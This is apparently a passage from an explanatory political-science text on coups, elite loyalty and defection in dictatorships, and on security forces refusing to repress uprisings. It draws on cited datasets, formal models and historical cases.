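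Part of this pattern may come from the sources. A second coder who went through Bolivia's history as a check missed two regime changes by coup in the 1930s that the first coder had found in a single book. Small countries with few written histories probably had more coups than anyone has recorded. But Djuve and colleagues report that their coders agreed on most changes, and gaps in the record would not easily explain why coups rose in the 1960s and fell after the 1970s, since news coverage improved throughout. Their data end in 2016, so they cannot show whether the coups since 2020 are the start of another wave or a cluster in a few neighbouring countries.

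### What falls with the ruler

Some successful coups remove only the ruler, while others also end the regime. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 78 successful coups in dictatorships between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 were reshuffling coups and 38 were regime-change coups. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's removal of Habib Bourguiba in Tunisia in 1987 was a reshuffling coup, because Ben Ali was Bourguiba's prime minister and the ruling party stayed in office. The Portuguese officers' coup of 1974 and the overthrow of Emperor Haile Selassie in Ethiopia the same year were regime-change coups.

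The list also supports the earlier points about trend and weighting. Sixty-five of the 78 coups took place before 1990, and Bolivia and Burkina Faso had five each.

Researchers can classify successful coups fairly mechanically by looking at who governed afterwards. A coup counts as a reshuffle if one officer replaces another and the regime survives, even if the new leader promises elections, because nobody can know at the time whether he will hold them. It counts as a regime change if he promises elections and also hands power to civilians.

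Classifying a failed coup requires a guess about what the plotters would have done had they succeeded. In 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard took three Haitian coast guard ships and shelled François Duvalier's palace, then sailed with his crews to the American base at Guantanamo. The appendix classes this as an attempted regime change, on the grounds that Duvalier had sidelined the regular forces and one of their officers would probably have ruled without Duvalier's family. In 1989 four Haitian officers kidnapped the ruling general, Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him, but his guards rescued him there. The appendix classes this as an attempted reshuffle. Both judgements are sensible, but they can't be confirmed because the attempts failed.

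A nearly even division between the two kinds means that a successful coup, taken alone, is weak evidence that a regime has ended. In this respect coups resemble leadership changes in general. The figures from Geddes and colleagues for postwar dictatorships work out as follows for 100 changes of leader:

- In about 55, the regime carries on under someone else.
- In about 45 the regime ends. (The match with the 45 dictators whom insiders threw out is a coincidence.)
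- More than half of those 45 endings lead to another dictatorship, which makes at least 23.
- That leaves at most 22 that lead to democracy.

When a dictator falls, the regime survives more often than not, and democracy follows just over a fifth of the time.

The risk of losing power varies widely by type of dictatorship. Excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, military rulers had a 16 to 20 percent chance of losing office in any year, depending on the dataset, and their regimes had a 13 percent chance of ending. The chance was about 5 percent for monarchs and about 2 percent for monarchies. If those rates held steady, half of a group of military regimes would end within about five years, and half of a group of monarchies within about 34. In personalist regimes, the rate at which leaders lose office is close to the rate at which regimes end. Dominant parties change leaders somewhat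 more often than royal families do.

The way a regime ends is also correlated with what replaces it. Geddes and colleagues classify coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions as coerced endings, and elections and rule changes by insiders as non-coerced. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of non-coerced endings. More than 80 percent of personalist regimes ended through coercion.

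Geddes and colleagues did not show that force prevents democracy. They did not control for other differences between the regimes, and the rulers most likely to negotiate are those who expect to do well under democracy. That expectation is reasonable, since 60 percent of outgoing rulers escaped exile, prison and death when democracy followed, compared with 27 percent when a new dictatorship took over. The chance of a safe exit after democratization was 80 percent for leaders of dominant parties but only 36 percent for personalist rulers, who therefore have much less reason to bargain.

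Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report a lower rate of democratization for coups alone. Between 1946 and 2012, democracy followed 10 percent of successful coups, compared with 45 percent of revolts and 20 percent of all ousters. The rate for coups is low partly because reshuffling coups leave the dictatorship in place. If about half of successful coups are reshuffles and none of those leads promptly to democracy, then democracy follows roughly one in five regime-change coups. This rough calculation combines two datasets covering different periods, but the result is close to the rate for coerced endings in general.

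### Coups from above and from below

One might expect coup plotters with more to lose from a change of regime to preserve more of the existing one. Albrecht and colleagues tested a version of this idea with data on 477 coup attempts by soldiers between 1950 and 2017. They separated coups from above, whose leaders belong to the political elite, from coups from below, whose leaders are soldiers outside it. The elite includes defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, but not a colonel who commands a regiment and has no share in government.

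Albrecht and colleagues classify coups by the plotters' political position rather than their military rank, because many armies hand out senior ranks freely. They class the 1952 coup against Egypt's monarchy, led by Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, as a coup from below, even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, took part. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed Naguib aside in 1954, but he now sat on the junta, so the second coup came from above.

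Coups from above succeeded 76.4 percent of the time and coups from below 29 percent. Senior officers can coordinate more easily and are more likely to persuade other units that the outcome is already settled. Soldiers outside the elite nevertheless made 286 of the 477 attempts, including 36 of the 54 since 2000. At a 29 percent success rate, they carried out only about 83 of the 229 successful coups, so most rulers who fell to a coup were overthrown by members of their own elite.

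Albrecht and colleagues compared years in which a dictatorship had experienced a coup that year or in the previous two with years in which it had not. They adjusted for income, growth, regime type and several other conditions. The likelihood of a transition to democracy was about 105 percent higher after a coup from below, but they found no statistically significant change after a coup from above. They argue that officers outside the elite share more of ordinary people's grievances and have to rebuild the ruling coalition, which leaves a period of uncertainty in which democracy might emerge even if the plotters never wanted it.

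Democratization remains unlikely after either kind of coup. Their data contain 116 transitions to democracy in about 4,000 country-years, or some 3 percent a year, so even double the usual rate is only about 6 percent. The contrast between the two kinds of coup is also less secure than the summary suggests. The model's estimates were positive for both, at 0.50 for coups from above and 0.80 for coups from below, each with a standard error of about a third. Only the estimate for coups from below is statistically significant by the usual test, but the gap between the two is small enough to be chance. However, Albrecht and colleagues find the same pattern when they rerun the models of three earlier studies, which supports the contrast.

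Another of their results seems to conflict with the idea that coups from above preserve the regime. A change from one dictatorship to another became more than ten times as likely after a coup from above, compared with seven times as likely after a coup from below, so senior officers evidently end many regimes. Part of the difference probably arises because the model counts successful and failed coups together, and coups from above fail less often. Still, it is safer to conclude that coups from above tend to keep a country authoritarian, whether under the old regime or a new one.

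### Whether coups help democracy

The economist Paul Collier suggested in 2009 that coups, and the threat of them, could be used to foster democracy. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell later found that dictatorships were more likely to democratize after a coup. The reasoning is that a coup can remove a ruler whom no election would remove, and that the new leaders need recognition and money from abroad.

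Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans (2014) found that coups tended to lead to elections after 1991 but not during the Cold War. They credited Western governments, which had begun to press for elections as a condition of normal relations. If so, the benefit depends on foreign pressure and could disappear without it. Albrecht and colleagues add that Marinov and Goemans define coups quite differently from other researchers, and that in their results military coups in the narrower sense made elections less likely.

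George Derpanopoulos and colleagues (2016) reject the optimistic view of coups. In their analysis, coups against dictators mostly produce new dictatorships and more repression. The dispute is partly statistical. They included a fixed effect for each regime, so the model compares a regime only with itself in other years. This removes lasting differences between regimes, such as wealth or a history of democracy, that might make both coups and democratization more likely. But a regime can democratize only once, at its end, and for a regime that never does, the outcome doesn't vary. Michael Miller, who had argued in 2012 that coups can make democratization more likely, particularly after a period of economic development, objected that the method could bias the results for this kind of question.

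The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 10 percent of successful coups. Thyne and Powell compared dictatorships that had coups with those that had none, which had a tiny chance of democratizing in any given year. A coup could double or triple that chance and still lead to another dictatorship nine times in ten. A citizen deciding whether to support a coup should consider both findings and what else might have removed the ruler.

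The disagreement over elections is also about what to count, because a coup leader can hold an election without giving up power. Oisín Tansey argues that some plotters meet international demands for a vote and then return as authoritarian leaders. Brice Oligui Nguema, who overthrew Bongo in Gabon in 2023, won the presidential election in 2025. That vote would support the Marinov and Goemans argument in a dataset of elections, but it might not appear in a dataset of democratic transitions.

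The evidence on coups against elected governments is more discouraging. Albrecht and colleagues cite a study by Sharan Grewal and Yasser Kureshi in which plotters who had overthrown elected leaders were less likely to justify themselves by holding elections. They also cite Nancy Bermeo's finding that coups whose leaders promise to defend democracy rarely lead to it. Index on Censorship observes that the generals who took power in Africa between 2021 and 2023 showed no interest in returning to civilian rule, whatever they had promised. In allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026), John Mukum Mbaku cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that coups can cut economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the year they occur.

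A coup against an entrenched dictator probably makes democracy somewhat more likely, though the chance remains small and the usual result is another dictator. The increase may be larger when the plotters come from outside the elite and when foreign governments insist on a real election.

### What never enters the data

The datasets agree much more closely on successful coups than on failed ones. Four collections that Albrecht and colleagues compare for 1950 to 2017 list 207 to 235 successful coups, but 409 to 530 attempts in total. Failures are harder to verify, and some may never have happened. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* flags an attempt as possibly staged when the only evidence comes from the ruler and opponents accuse him of inventing it to get rid of rivals.

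Coup datasets leave out plots that end before any troops move, whether the police broke them up or the plotters lost their nerve. They also leave out bargains between rulers and insiders. If the generals let a president know that they are unhappy, and he raises their pay and dismisses a minister they dislike, their power to remove him has won them concessions, but no coup dataset records it.

In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimate each leader's risk of a coup and of a revolution from facts such as the leader's health, then examine whether leaders at high risk change their country's institutions. They argue that rulers open up politically when the population is the greater danger and concentrate power when insiders are. If this is right, coups that never take place strongly influence how dictators govern. The findings depend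 on the risk estimates, though, and estimating the probability of an event that did not happen leaves a lot of room for error.

A list of ousted leaders leaves out the effects of failed coups. In a study of dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, Timoneda found that rulers rapidly gathered power into their own hands after surviving an attempt. The attempt reveals a threat and gives the ruler a motive and an excuse to move against the rest of the coalition. An elite split can therefore remove a dictator or, if the coup fails, free him from the people who used to restrain him.

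A low number of coups is very hard to interpret. Ten years without an attempt might mean that the generals are content or that they are too frightened to talk to one another, and the data would look the same in either case.

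## Why insiders stay loyal or turn against a ruler

Generals may keep a ruler in office because they are content or because they are afraid, but the frightened ones can change sides much faster. A rival has to offer a contented general more than the ruler does, while a frightened general may only need to learn that his colleagues feel the same way. Loyalty therefore depends on both what the ruler gives insiders and what they expect one another to do.

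### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory, which sorts governments by the sizes of the selectorate and the winning coalition, focuses mainly on what the ruler gives supporters. A ruler has to give coalition members at least as much as they could expect to get from a rival, and that may be far less than the rival promises.

The University of Chicago lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023) give a simple version of the model. Suppose a ruler has revenue of 100 and needs a coalition of 10 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, and that public goods cost too much to be worth providing, so all spending goes on private rewards. A challenger could promise 10 to each of ten supporters. But he will choose his coalition only after taking power, and in the model everyone in the selectorate then has the same 1 percent chance of a place. His promise is therefore worth 0.1 to a member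 of the current coalition. The ruler can keep all ten members by paying each slightly more than 0.1, which costs about 1 in total and leaves about 99.

In general, the ruler has to spend revenue multiplied by the coalition's share of the selectorate. The table applies this to revenue of 100.

| Coalition | Selectorate | Chance of a place under the challenger | Pay needed per member | Total cost of loyalty |
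|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 5 | 50 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1 | 50 |

A ruler spends least on loyalty when he needs only a few supporters and has many people who could replace them. But a king who can choose supporters only from a small royal family has to pay his relatives well, because any of them would have a good chance of being among the next king's supporters.

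The model depends on members not believing the challenger's promises. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, explain their doubt by personal affinity, such as friendship or a shared ideology. Everyone knows whom the current ruler likes, but nobody finds out whom the challenger likes until he takes office. He may then drop the people who helped him for others he trusts more.

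Insiders lose more by being dropped from a small coalition than from a large one. In one example, a leader has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. Ten coalition members would rather split the money and get $100 each. A hundred members would get only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good, which they would still enjoy if a new leader left them out.

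The 1 percent figure is the weak point because it rests on the assumption that every member of the selectorate counts equally toward a coalition, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues present as a simplification. That assumption fits easily replaced party officials much better than it fits a security chief. A tank brigade commander, for example, knows that a challenger who needs his brigade has every reason to look after him, at least until the challenger is safely in power.

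### Loyalty to a dying ruler

In a more realistic version, the challenger pays his helpers in full during the takeover and decides afterwards whom to keep. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) use this version in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* to explain why illness is so dangerous for rulers. Suppose the revenue, coalition and selectorate are the same as before, and a secure place in the coalition is worth another 9 (an invented number) in later years.

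- The challenger can offer a defector 10 now and a 1 percent chance of the 9 later, or about 10.1 in all.
- A healthy, established ruler will keep the member on, so the later 9 is safe. Paying 1.1 now is enough.
- If the ruler has an even chance of dying soon, a successor may well reshuffle the coalition. Staying is worth only about 4.5 in later years, and the ruler has to pay about 5.5 now.
- A ruler who is certain to die soon has to match the full 10, which uses up all the revenue.

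To test the idea, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to find out what former leaders had died of. Close colleagues usually notice a chronic illness such as cancer, whereas an infection gives them little warning. Among 1,473 leaders of democracies and dictatorships, the risk of removal by domestic opponents was nearly four times higher for leaders in the year a chronic illness would kill them than for healthy leaders, and about two and a half times higher for those about to die of other natural causes. Economic growth rose as chronically ill leaders neared death, which suggests that they did not lose power simply because they governed badly. The rise also fits the theory, in which an ailing ruler has to spend more on supporters.

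The fourfold figure includes ordinary losses of office as well as coups. When only coups, revolts and other irregular removals are counted, leaders who would die of a chronic illness in the following year faced about a 70 percent higher risk, a result just short of statistical significance. The true effect could be larger, because when a ruler dies in a coup, any illness that might have prompted it goes unrecorded. The study also relies on a five-point scale of coalition size that other scholars have criticized.

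Another result makes it harder to explain coups with this theory. Under the theory, loyalty should harden once a ruler has replaced the people who brought him to power with people he trusts. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find signs of this in *Political Life Cycles*, since leaders provide fewer total benefits the longer they rule, and private rewards make up a growing share of them. In small-coalition governments, the risk of removal by regular means falls steeply with time in office, but the risk of a coup or revolt stays roughly constant.

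Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that supporters of the Shah of Iran in 1979 and of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 let protesters win because both rulers were chronically ill. But the Shah hid his cancer from nearly everyone, so it is doubtful that many of his generals could have acted on it.

### A ruler who takes more than his share

All this assumes that the ruler keeps his promises to his allies, while Svolik's work on power-sharing examines rulers who do not. No court in a dictatorship can enforce a deal between the ruler and his allies, because a court that strong would limit the power they all want to monopolize. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, conclude that only the allies' threat to rebel and install someone else makes the ruler keep the deal.

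A ruler can cheat insiders by keeping money or by gathering power. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* concentrates on power. Insiders may see the ruler dismiss a minister or form a new guard regiment, but they can't be sure whether he is solving a problem or preparing to do without them. A coup is a drastic response to a single dismissal, so they let it pass. After enough small steps, they may be too weak to respond to a large one. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while insiders can still threaten the ruler and established once they no longer can.

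In Boix and Svolik's model, simple arithmetic determines when the threat stops being credible. For example, a government might need 60 percent of the country's political power behind it, counting troops, money and local influence.

If the ruler personally holds 10 percent, he needs allies who hold 50 to reach the 60 percent required to govern. People outside the coalition hold the remaining 40. A challenger who wins over all of them still needs another 20, or two fifths of the ruler's allies. If the ruler's own share grows to 30 percent, he needs allies with only 30, and the challenger has to win over two thirds of them. At 40 percent, every ally would have to defect. Beyond that point the ruler still needs some allies to govern, but nobody can form a government without him, so his allies cannot credibly threaten to replace him.

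In the model, allies can't be sure how good the challenger's offer is, and each forms a slightly different impression of it. An ally who is exactly undecided can't tell whether he is more or less impressed than the others, so he treats every level of support for the rebellion as equally likely. To him, the chance of failure therefore equals the share of allies the rebellion needs. He joins if the challenger's offer is larger than that share multiplied by the sum of the ruler's pay and the punishment for a failed rebellion. If the pay is 4 and the punishment is 20, the challenger has to offer more than 9.6 when the rebellion needs two fifths of the allies, and more than 16 when it needs two thirds.

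The threat is therefore most credible when the ruler depends on many allies, failed challenges bring little punishment, and the challenger can offer those allies a good deal. The formula also implies that a ruler can stay equally safe by paying allies more or by punishing disloyalty more harshly.

Allies often don't know how much money a ruler has to share. If he pays them nothing and blames a bad year, they can't tell whether he is lying. If they always believed him, he would claim a bad year every time. So they have to consider backing a challenger whenever he doesn't pay, and an honest ruler can fall in a recession. A politburo or council that sees the accounts prevents some of these pointless rebellions, and Boix and Svolik find that dictators with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to downturns. It is unclear how much of this is due to the institutions, because allies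 strong enough to demand a council may also be strong enough to keep the regime stable without one.

A council can't restrain a ruler whose allies have lost the power to rebel. The formal rules of the Soviet Politburo hardly changed after Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938, but he then made the main decisions with four to eight favourites, often late at night and without minutes. When his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, his colleagues began to meet without him, about forty times a year between 1950 and 1952, and set up committees with clear rules. Collective leadership returned after his death. In 1957 several members suspected that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to get rid of them, so they tried to unseat him first but failed.

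The model explains why the Politburo could not restrain Stalin in 1940. It is less clear why its members had not stopped him earlier, when they still could. Secrecy is only part of the answer, because insiders usually notice when a colleague disappears. Each member also needed to know how the others would respond.

### Moving together

Suppose an officer would gain 10 by joining a successful coup, lose 20 by joining a failed one, and get nothing by staying out. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. If staying loyal is worth 4 instead of nothing, joining is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8.

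That calculation assumes that a loyal officer keeps his 4 whoever wins. If the plotters would stop paying him, the threshold falls to about 0.71. If they would also punish his loyalty with a loss of 10, it falls to about 0.55. An officer who fears being on the losing side may join a coup that he thinks is only slightly more likely to succeed than fail.

A coup's chance of success depends on how many officers join. Suppose ten commanders all want the ruler gone, but each will join a coup only if they think it has at least an 80 percent chance of success. If they all put the chance at 50 percent, nobody joins and any attempt fails. If they all put it at 90 percent, everyone joins and the coup succeeds. The same commanders with the same grievances could produce either outcome, depending on what they expect.

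For this reason, an event can split a regime without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler:

- A rumour that the capital's garrison has joined a plot might raise the expected chance of success from 0.7 to 0.85. It has more effect if officers know that their colleagues have heard it too.
- An election sets a date by which ambitious insiders have to choose, and a bad result shows all of them at the same moment how weak the ruler is.
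- When the ruler falls ill, loyalty has less of a future. If its value drops from 4 to 1, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7.
- A lost war may leave the ruler less able to punish anyone. If the cost of a failed coup falls from 20 to 10, the threshold again drops to 0.7, and angry soldiers make success more likely.

In their later article on threats that never materialize, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that insiders who doubt a ruler's survival become reluctant to take risks for him and start looking for their next source of rewards. Their reluctance makes his fall more likely, which gives other insiders more reason to doubt him.

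In *Seizing Power*, Singh builds a theory of coups on this logic, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). On this view, the plotters win if they persuade other officers that almost the whole army is already with them. The side with more firepower can lose, and popularity doesn't decide the outcome either.

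Singh calls this "making a fact", and according to a review in Australian Outlook it can be pure bluff. Plotters traditionally head for the main radio station because every officer hears the broadcast and knows that the others are listening. The Spanish king's telephone calls in 1981 served the same purpose for the government.

Singh finds that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, much as Albrecht and colleagues found for coups from within the political elite. But generals also command more troops than captains, so this doesn't show whether they win by shaping other officers' beliefs or by force. Capturing the radio station is ambiguous for the same reason, since plotters who can take a guarded building in the capital have already shown some strength. Singh's study of seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 helps, because his interviews cover what officers believed at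 the time. However, an officer who changed sides has a motive to say later that the outcome already looked settled.

Some insiders may not calculate like this. Song, in *Trends in Political Science Research*, reviews work published between 2018 and 2025 and notes growing interest in contingency, routine and non-rational decisions. A colonel who obeys out of habit has no threshold at which a rumour would make him defect, at least until something breaks the habit.

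### When everyone waits for someone else

In a coordination game, an officer becomes more willing to act when he thinks others will act too. An argument published in 2026 concerns the opposite situation, in which several insiders are each strong enough to restrain the ruler. All of them would be safer if one did, but whoever confronts the ruler risks prison or worse, while the others benefit without taking that risk. Each is therefore tempted to free ride.

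A standard game called the volunteer's dilemma shows how the number of insiders affects whether anyone restrains the ruler. Suppose that restraining the ruler is worth 5 to every insider, but the one who does it loses 3. A lone insider will always act, since 5 is more than 3. If there are two insiders and they can't agree on who should act, the game's symmetric solution gives a 36 percent chance that neither does. The chance that nobody acts rises to 53 percent with five insiders and 57 percent with ten.

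Rulers with powerful colleagues may personalize their regimes by weakening those colleagues step by step. When Vladimir Putin took office in Russia, he had to deal with rich businessmen, security officials and holdovers from Boris Yeltsin's government. He weakened them gradually, and they never united to stop him.

The argument conflicts with the simplest reading of selectorate theory, in which a ruler should want the smallest possible coalition because it costs the least to pay. A larger coalition may be worse at defending itself. Whether this outweighs the extra expense probably depends on whether the ruler is threatened more by a shortage of money or by his colleagues.

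The evidence comes from attempted reshuffling coups in 2,515 country-years of dictatorship since 1946. The military attempted fewer coups as the ruling party grew stronger, and party officials attempted fewer as the military grew stronger. Armies that rely heavily on armoured vehicles find coups harder to stage, so party officials should be less inclined to wait for the military to act. As expected, a standard increase in mechanization was associated with a 12 percent rise in the likelihood of a party-led attempt.

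These results are suggestive, but the test is indirect. It measures the strength of two groups, not the number of powerful people each ruler faced. A strong party might also reduce military coups by watching officers or by giving them a government they like. The statistical model is designed to distinguish contented insiders from those who are merely waiting, but only by inference from regime characteristics.

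Mistrust would produce much the same pattern. Generals might hold back because they expect party leaders to side with the ruler, rather than because they expect party leaders to act against him. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that insiders who lack cohesion may be unable to check a dictator even if he has shared a lot of power with them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, likewise describe many dictatorships as a standoff between factions that cannot defeat one another. A ruler is safer among factions that distrust each other than among free riders, because free riders would act if they knew nobody else was going to and distrustful factions would not.

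### Who leaves, and when

Plots are hard to observe, so the best evidence on individual decisions comes from ruling parties that hold elections, where an insider can defect by running against the government. Reuter and Gandhi (2010), in *Economic Performance and Elite Defection from Hegemonic Parties*, studied 227 elections for chief executive between 1946 and 2004 in dictatorships that govern through a dominant party but let other parties compete. They found that defections became more likely as incomes declined. A bad economy gives a dissatisfied minister an issue to campaign on and may make voters more receptive.

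In Zimbabwe in 2008, a prominent defection during hyperinflation was not enough to remove Robert Mugabe, let alone his regime. Simba Makoni, a former finance minister and a member of the ruling party's politburo, ran against him for president. Few senior colleagues openly followed Makoni, and he won about 8 percent of the vote. Mugabe stayed in power after a violent second round.

Economic decline may matter less for coups. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a downturn greatly raises the risk of a mass uprising but only modestly raises the risk of a coup, although they acknowledge earlier research that identified poverty as the main cause of coups. The reason may be that a candidate needs unhappy voters, while a plotter needs officers, whom the ruler can keep paying for some time after the crisis has hit everyone else. Reuter and Gandhi's data can't settle the matter because they cover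 only public defections in regimes with contested elections.

Reuter and Szakonyi (2019), in *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, studied 4,291 ruling-party candidates in Russia. They expected politicians to defect when unsure that the regime would keep rewarding them. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, limited access to spoils or lacked formal institutions. Giving jobs to opponents may reduce the threat from outside the regime, but it leaves fewer jobs for loyal members and makes them less sure that their loyalty will be rewarded.

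The insiders most useful to a ruler often have the best alternatives to staying loyal. Politicians with personal followings or business connections were the most likely to leave their party, since they could continue their careers without it. Egorov and Sonin similarly note that a ruler who hires competent officials runs a greater risk of betrayal.

The Russian data are unusually detailed, but they describe one country whose regime survived. Switching parties can end a candidate's career, but a general who joins a coup risks his life. The findings about uncertain rewards probably apply to both candidates and generals. The finding about business connections may not apply to generals, because they need troops, which a ruler can take away by signing an order.

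Hale and Colton, in *Who Defects?*, provide more direct evidence that people watch one another. They surveyed the same Russians more than once during a wave of defections from Putin's party, United Russia, between 2008 and 2012. Some people left because they had changed their minds about the party, others because they saw people around them leaving. Those who left early tended to be younger, have less information of their own and feel less social pressure to fit in. But these were ordinary supporters. Insiders know far more about the regime and have more to lose, so the first insiders to defect may be quite different people.

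### Parties that hold insiders together

A ruling party can make loyalty more rewarding in the long term. An ambitious official who misses a promotion this year will stay if he believes the party will still be handing out promotions in ten years. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that a party can make the ruler's promises credible only if it controls access to political posts, so that the ruler can't simply give them to his friends, and insiders expect it to last. The ruler accepts this loss of control because it makes conspiracies, coups and rebellions less likely.

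Mexico is the classic case. In the four decades after independence in 1821, it had more than fifty presidents, about one every nine months. Boix and Svolik contrast this with the period after 1929, when the country's strongmen joined a single party that came to replace the president every six years without violence. A politician who lost one contest for the nomination could hope for a post under the next president. But Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former state governor, left the party in 1987 during a long economic crisis and ran against it the following year, as one would expect from Reuter and Gandhi's findings. The party still held the presidency until 2000.

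Magaloni's second condition is partly circular, because insiders stay when they expect the party to last, and it lasts because they stay. A shock that makes members doubt the party's future could therefore lead many to leave quickly, which is the same danger a ruler faces when officers are watching each other. The longer average life of single-party regimes in Geddes's data does not prove that parties cause cohesion, since insiders who already got on well may have found it easier to build a party.

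Del Río's *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* credits Jason Brownlee's 2007 book and a 2012 article by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way with showing that defection also depends on the strength of the party's internal bonds. Brownlee argued that ruling parties in Egypt and Malaysia kept elite quarrels inside the regime, while leaders in Iran and the Philippines had no such party to contain them. Levitsky and Way compared Kenya, Mozambique, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They argued that jobs and money hold a party together only in normal times, and that parties whose leaders fought a violent struggle together are better at surviving a crisis.

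Kenya fits their argument well. In 2002 President Daniel arap Moi chose Uhuru Kenyatta as the ruling party's next candidate, and several senior politicians who had wanted the nomination joined the opposition, which won the election. In Zimbabwe, where the ruling party had grown out of a guerrilla war, Makoni left almost alone. But four countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as that Zimbabwe's security forces were more willing to use violence for the government. Researchers who know which parties survived may also find it easier to see strong bonds in those parties.

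Strong bonds between insiders protect a regime better than they protect its leader. In 2017 Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, a fellow veteran of the guerrilla war, and appeared to be clearing the way for his wife to succeed him. The army's commanders, many of them veterans too, put Mugabe under house arrest, and the party that had stood by him in 2008 voted to replace him as its leader. He resigned within a week. Mnangagwa became president, and the same party remained in power.

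## When soldiers and police refuse to put down an uprising

A refusal to repress happens when a ruler orders or asks the security forces to put down an uprising with large-scale violence and they decline. This can bring down the ruler because nobody carries out the order. In a coup, by contrast, someone in the state apparatus sets out to unseat him, as Zimbabwe's generals did when they removed Robert Mugabe by sending soldiers to his house.

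Croissant and colleagues treat refusal as the milder of two ways an army can defect. In South Korea in 1960, and in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1989, the troops stayed in their barracks. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers refused more openly, climbing out of their armoured vehicles to pose with smiles for pictures with demonstrators.

A refusal can turn into a coup within days. In Madagascar in October 2025, an army unit called CAPSAT told soldiers to ignore orders to shoot at young protesters. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and one of the unit's colonels took power.

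### How an uprising reaches the army

The sequence usually starts with protests that neither concessions nor the police can stop. Most rulers would rather rely on police, militias and hired thugs, because calling in the army shows everyone that these have failed. It also gives the generals leverage, since they can make demands in return for defending the ruler. If they refuse to defend him, he has few people left to protect him, and he may resign, flee or hang on until he loses an election.

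Croissant and colleagues examined 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns against dictators between 1946 and 2014 and found that 40 reached this point. The table sorts the 40 by the army's first response.

| Army's first response | Uprisings | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 (of 5 with data) |
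| Used force on protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 | 5 |

Using force was the most common response, but it often failed to save the ruler. Twelve of the 19 rulers whose armies attacked the crowds lost office within a year, mostly because insiders then turned on them. Polish soldiers and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, and the Politburo soon pushed out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka. In Thailand, the king stepped in after the army fired on crowds in 1973 and 1992.

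The table covers only the army's first response, so Iran's uprising of 1978, when the Shah's army shot protesters, appears in the bottom row. In February 1979, after the Shah had left the country, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral and his last government collapsed. The police had already failed in all 40 cases, so the overall figure of 31 fallen rulers out of 40 is a poor guide to the danger that protests in general pose to rulers.

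Democracy followed refusals far more often than coups, but the refusals may not be the only cause. An army with little political power is probably more willing to refuse and less able to obstruct an elected government later. In seven of the countries where a refusal opened the way to democracy, the armed forces secured significant privileges during the transition.

### Whose refusal matters

A single conscript who won't shoot changes very little. When Chinese troops killed hundreds of protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in 1989, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternizing with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them. A ruler does not need the whole army. If it takes 10,000 soldiers to clear the capital and he has 200,000, then 95 percent of them could be unreliable and he would still have enough, provided he knew which ones to send. (Automated policing could lower the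 number further.)

Refusal by the top commanders matters most, because they decide whether to pass the order on. But their decision depends partly on the ranks below them. A general who expects his battalions to disobey risks breaking up the army by giving the order, and Geddes argues that most professional officers fear that more than a change of government. They may therefore prefer to let the ruler fall. This means conscripts can decide the outcome without ever disobeying an order, if the generals expect them to disobey.

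Mid-ranking officers matter when they control something the ruler badly needs. On 14 January 2011 Samir Tarhouni, who led the Tunisian police's anti-terrorist brigade, detained relatives of the president's wife at Tunis airport on his own initiative. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia the same day. A story spread widely afterwards that the army chief, Rachid Ammar, had refused an order to shoot, though it is doubtful that he received one.

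### Why some Arab armies held in 2011

Eva Bellin, a political scientist writing soon after the Arab uprisings, put most weight on how officers get their jobs. An institutionalized army promotes officers according to rules, and they expect it to outlive any president. Officers in a patrimonial army owe their posts to kinship, sect or the ruler's favour, and expect to lose everything if he goes. She also argued that shooting does an army more harm when the crowd is large, peaceful and drawn from every part of society.

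Zoltan Barany's *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016) lists several factors that affect how an army responds to an uprising, including the army's cohesion, whether its soldiers are conscripts or volunteers, how the government has treated it, the size and make-up of the crowd, and foreign influence.

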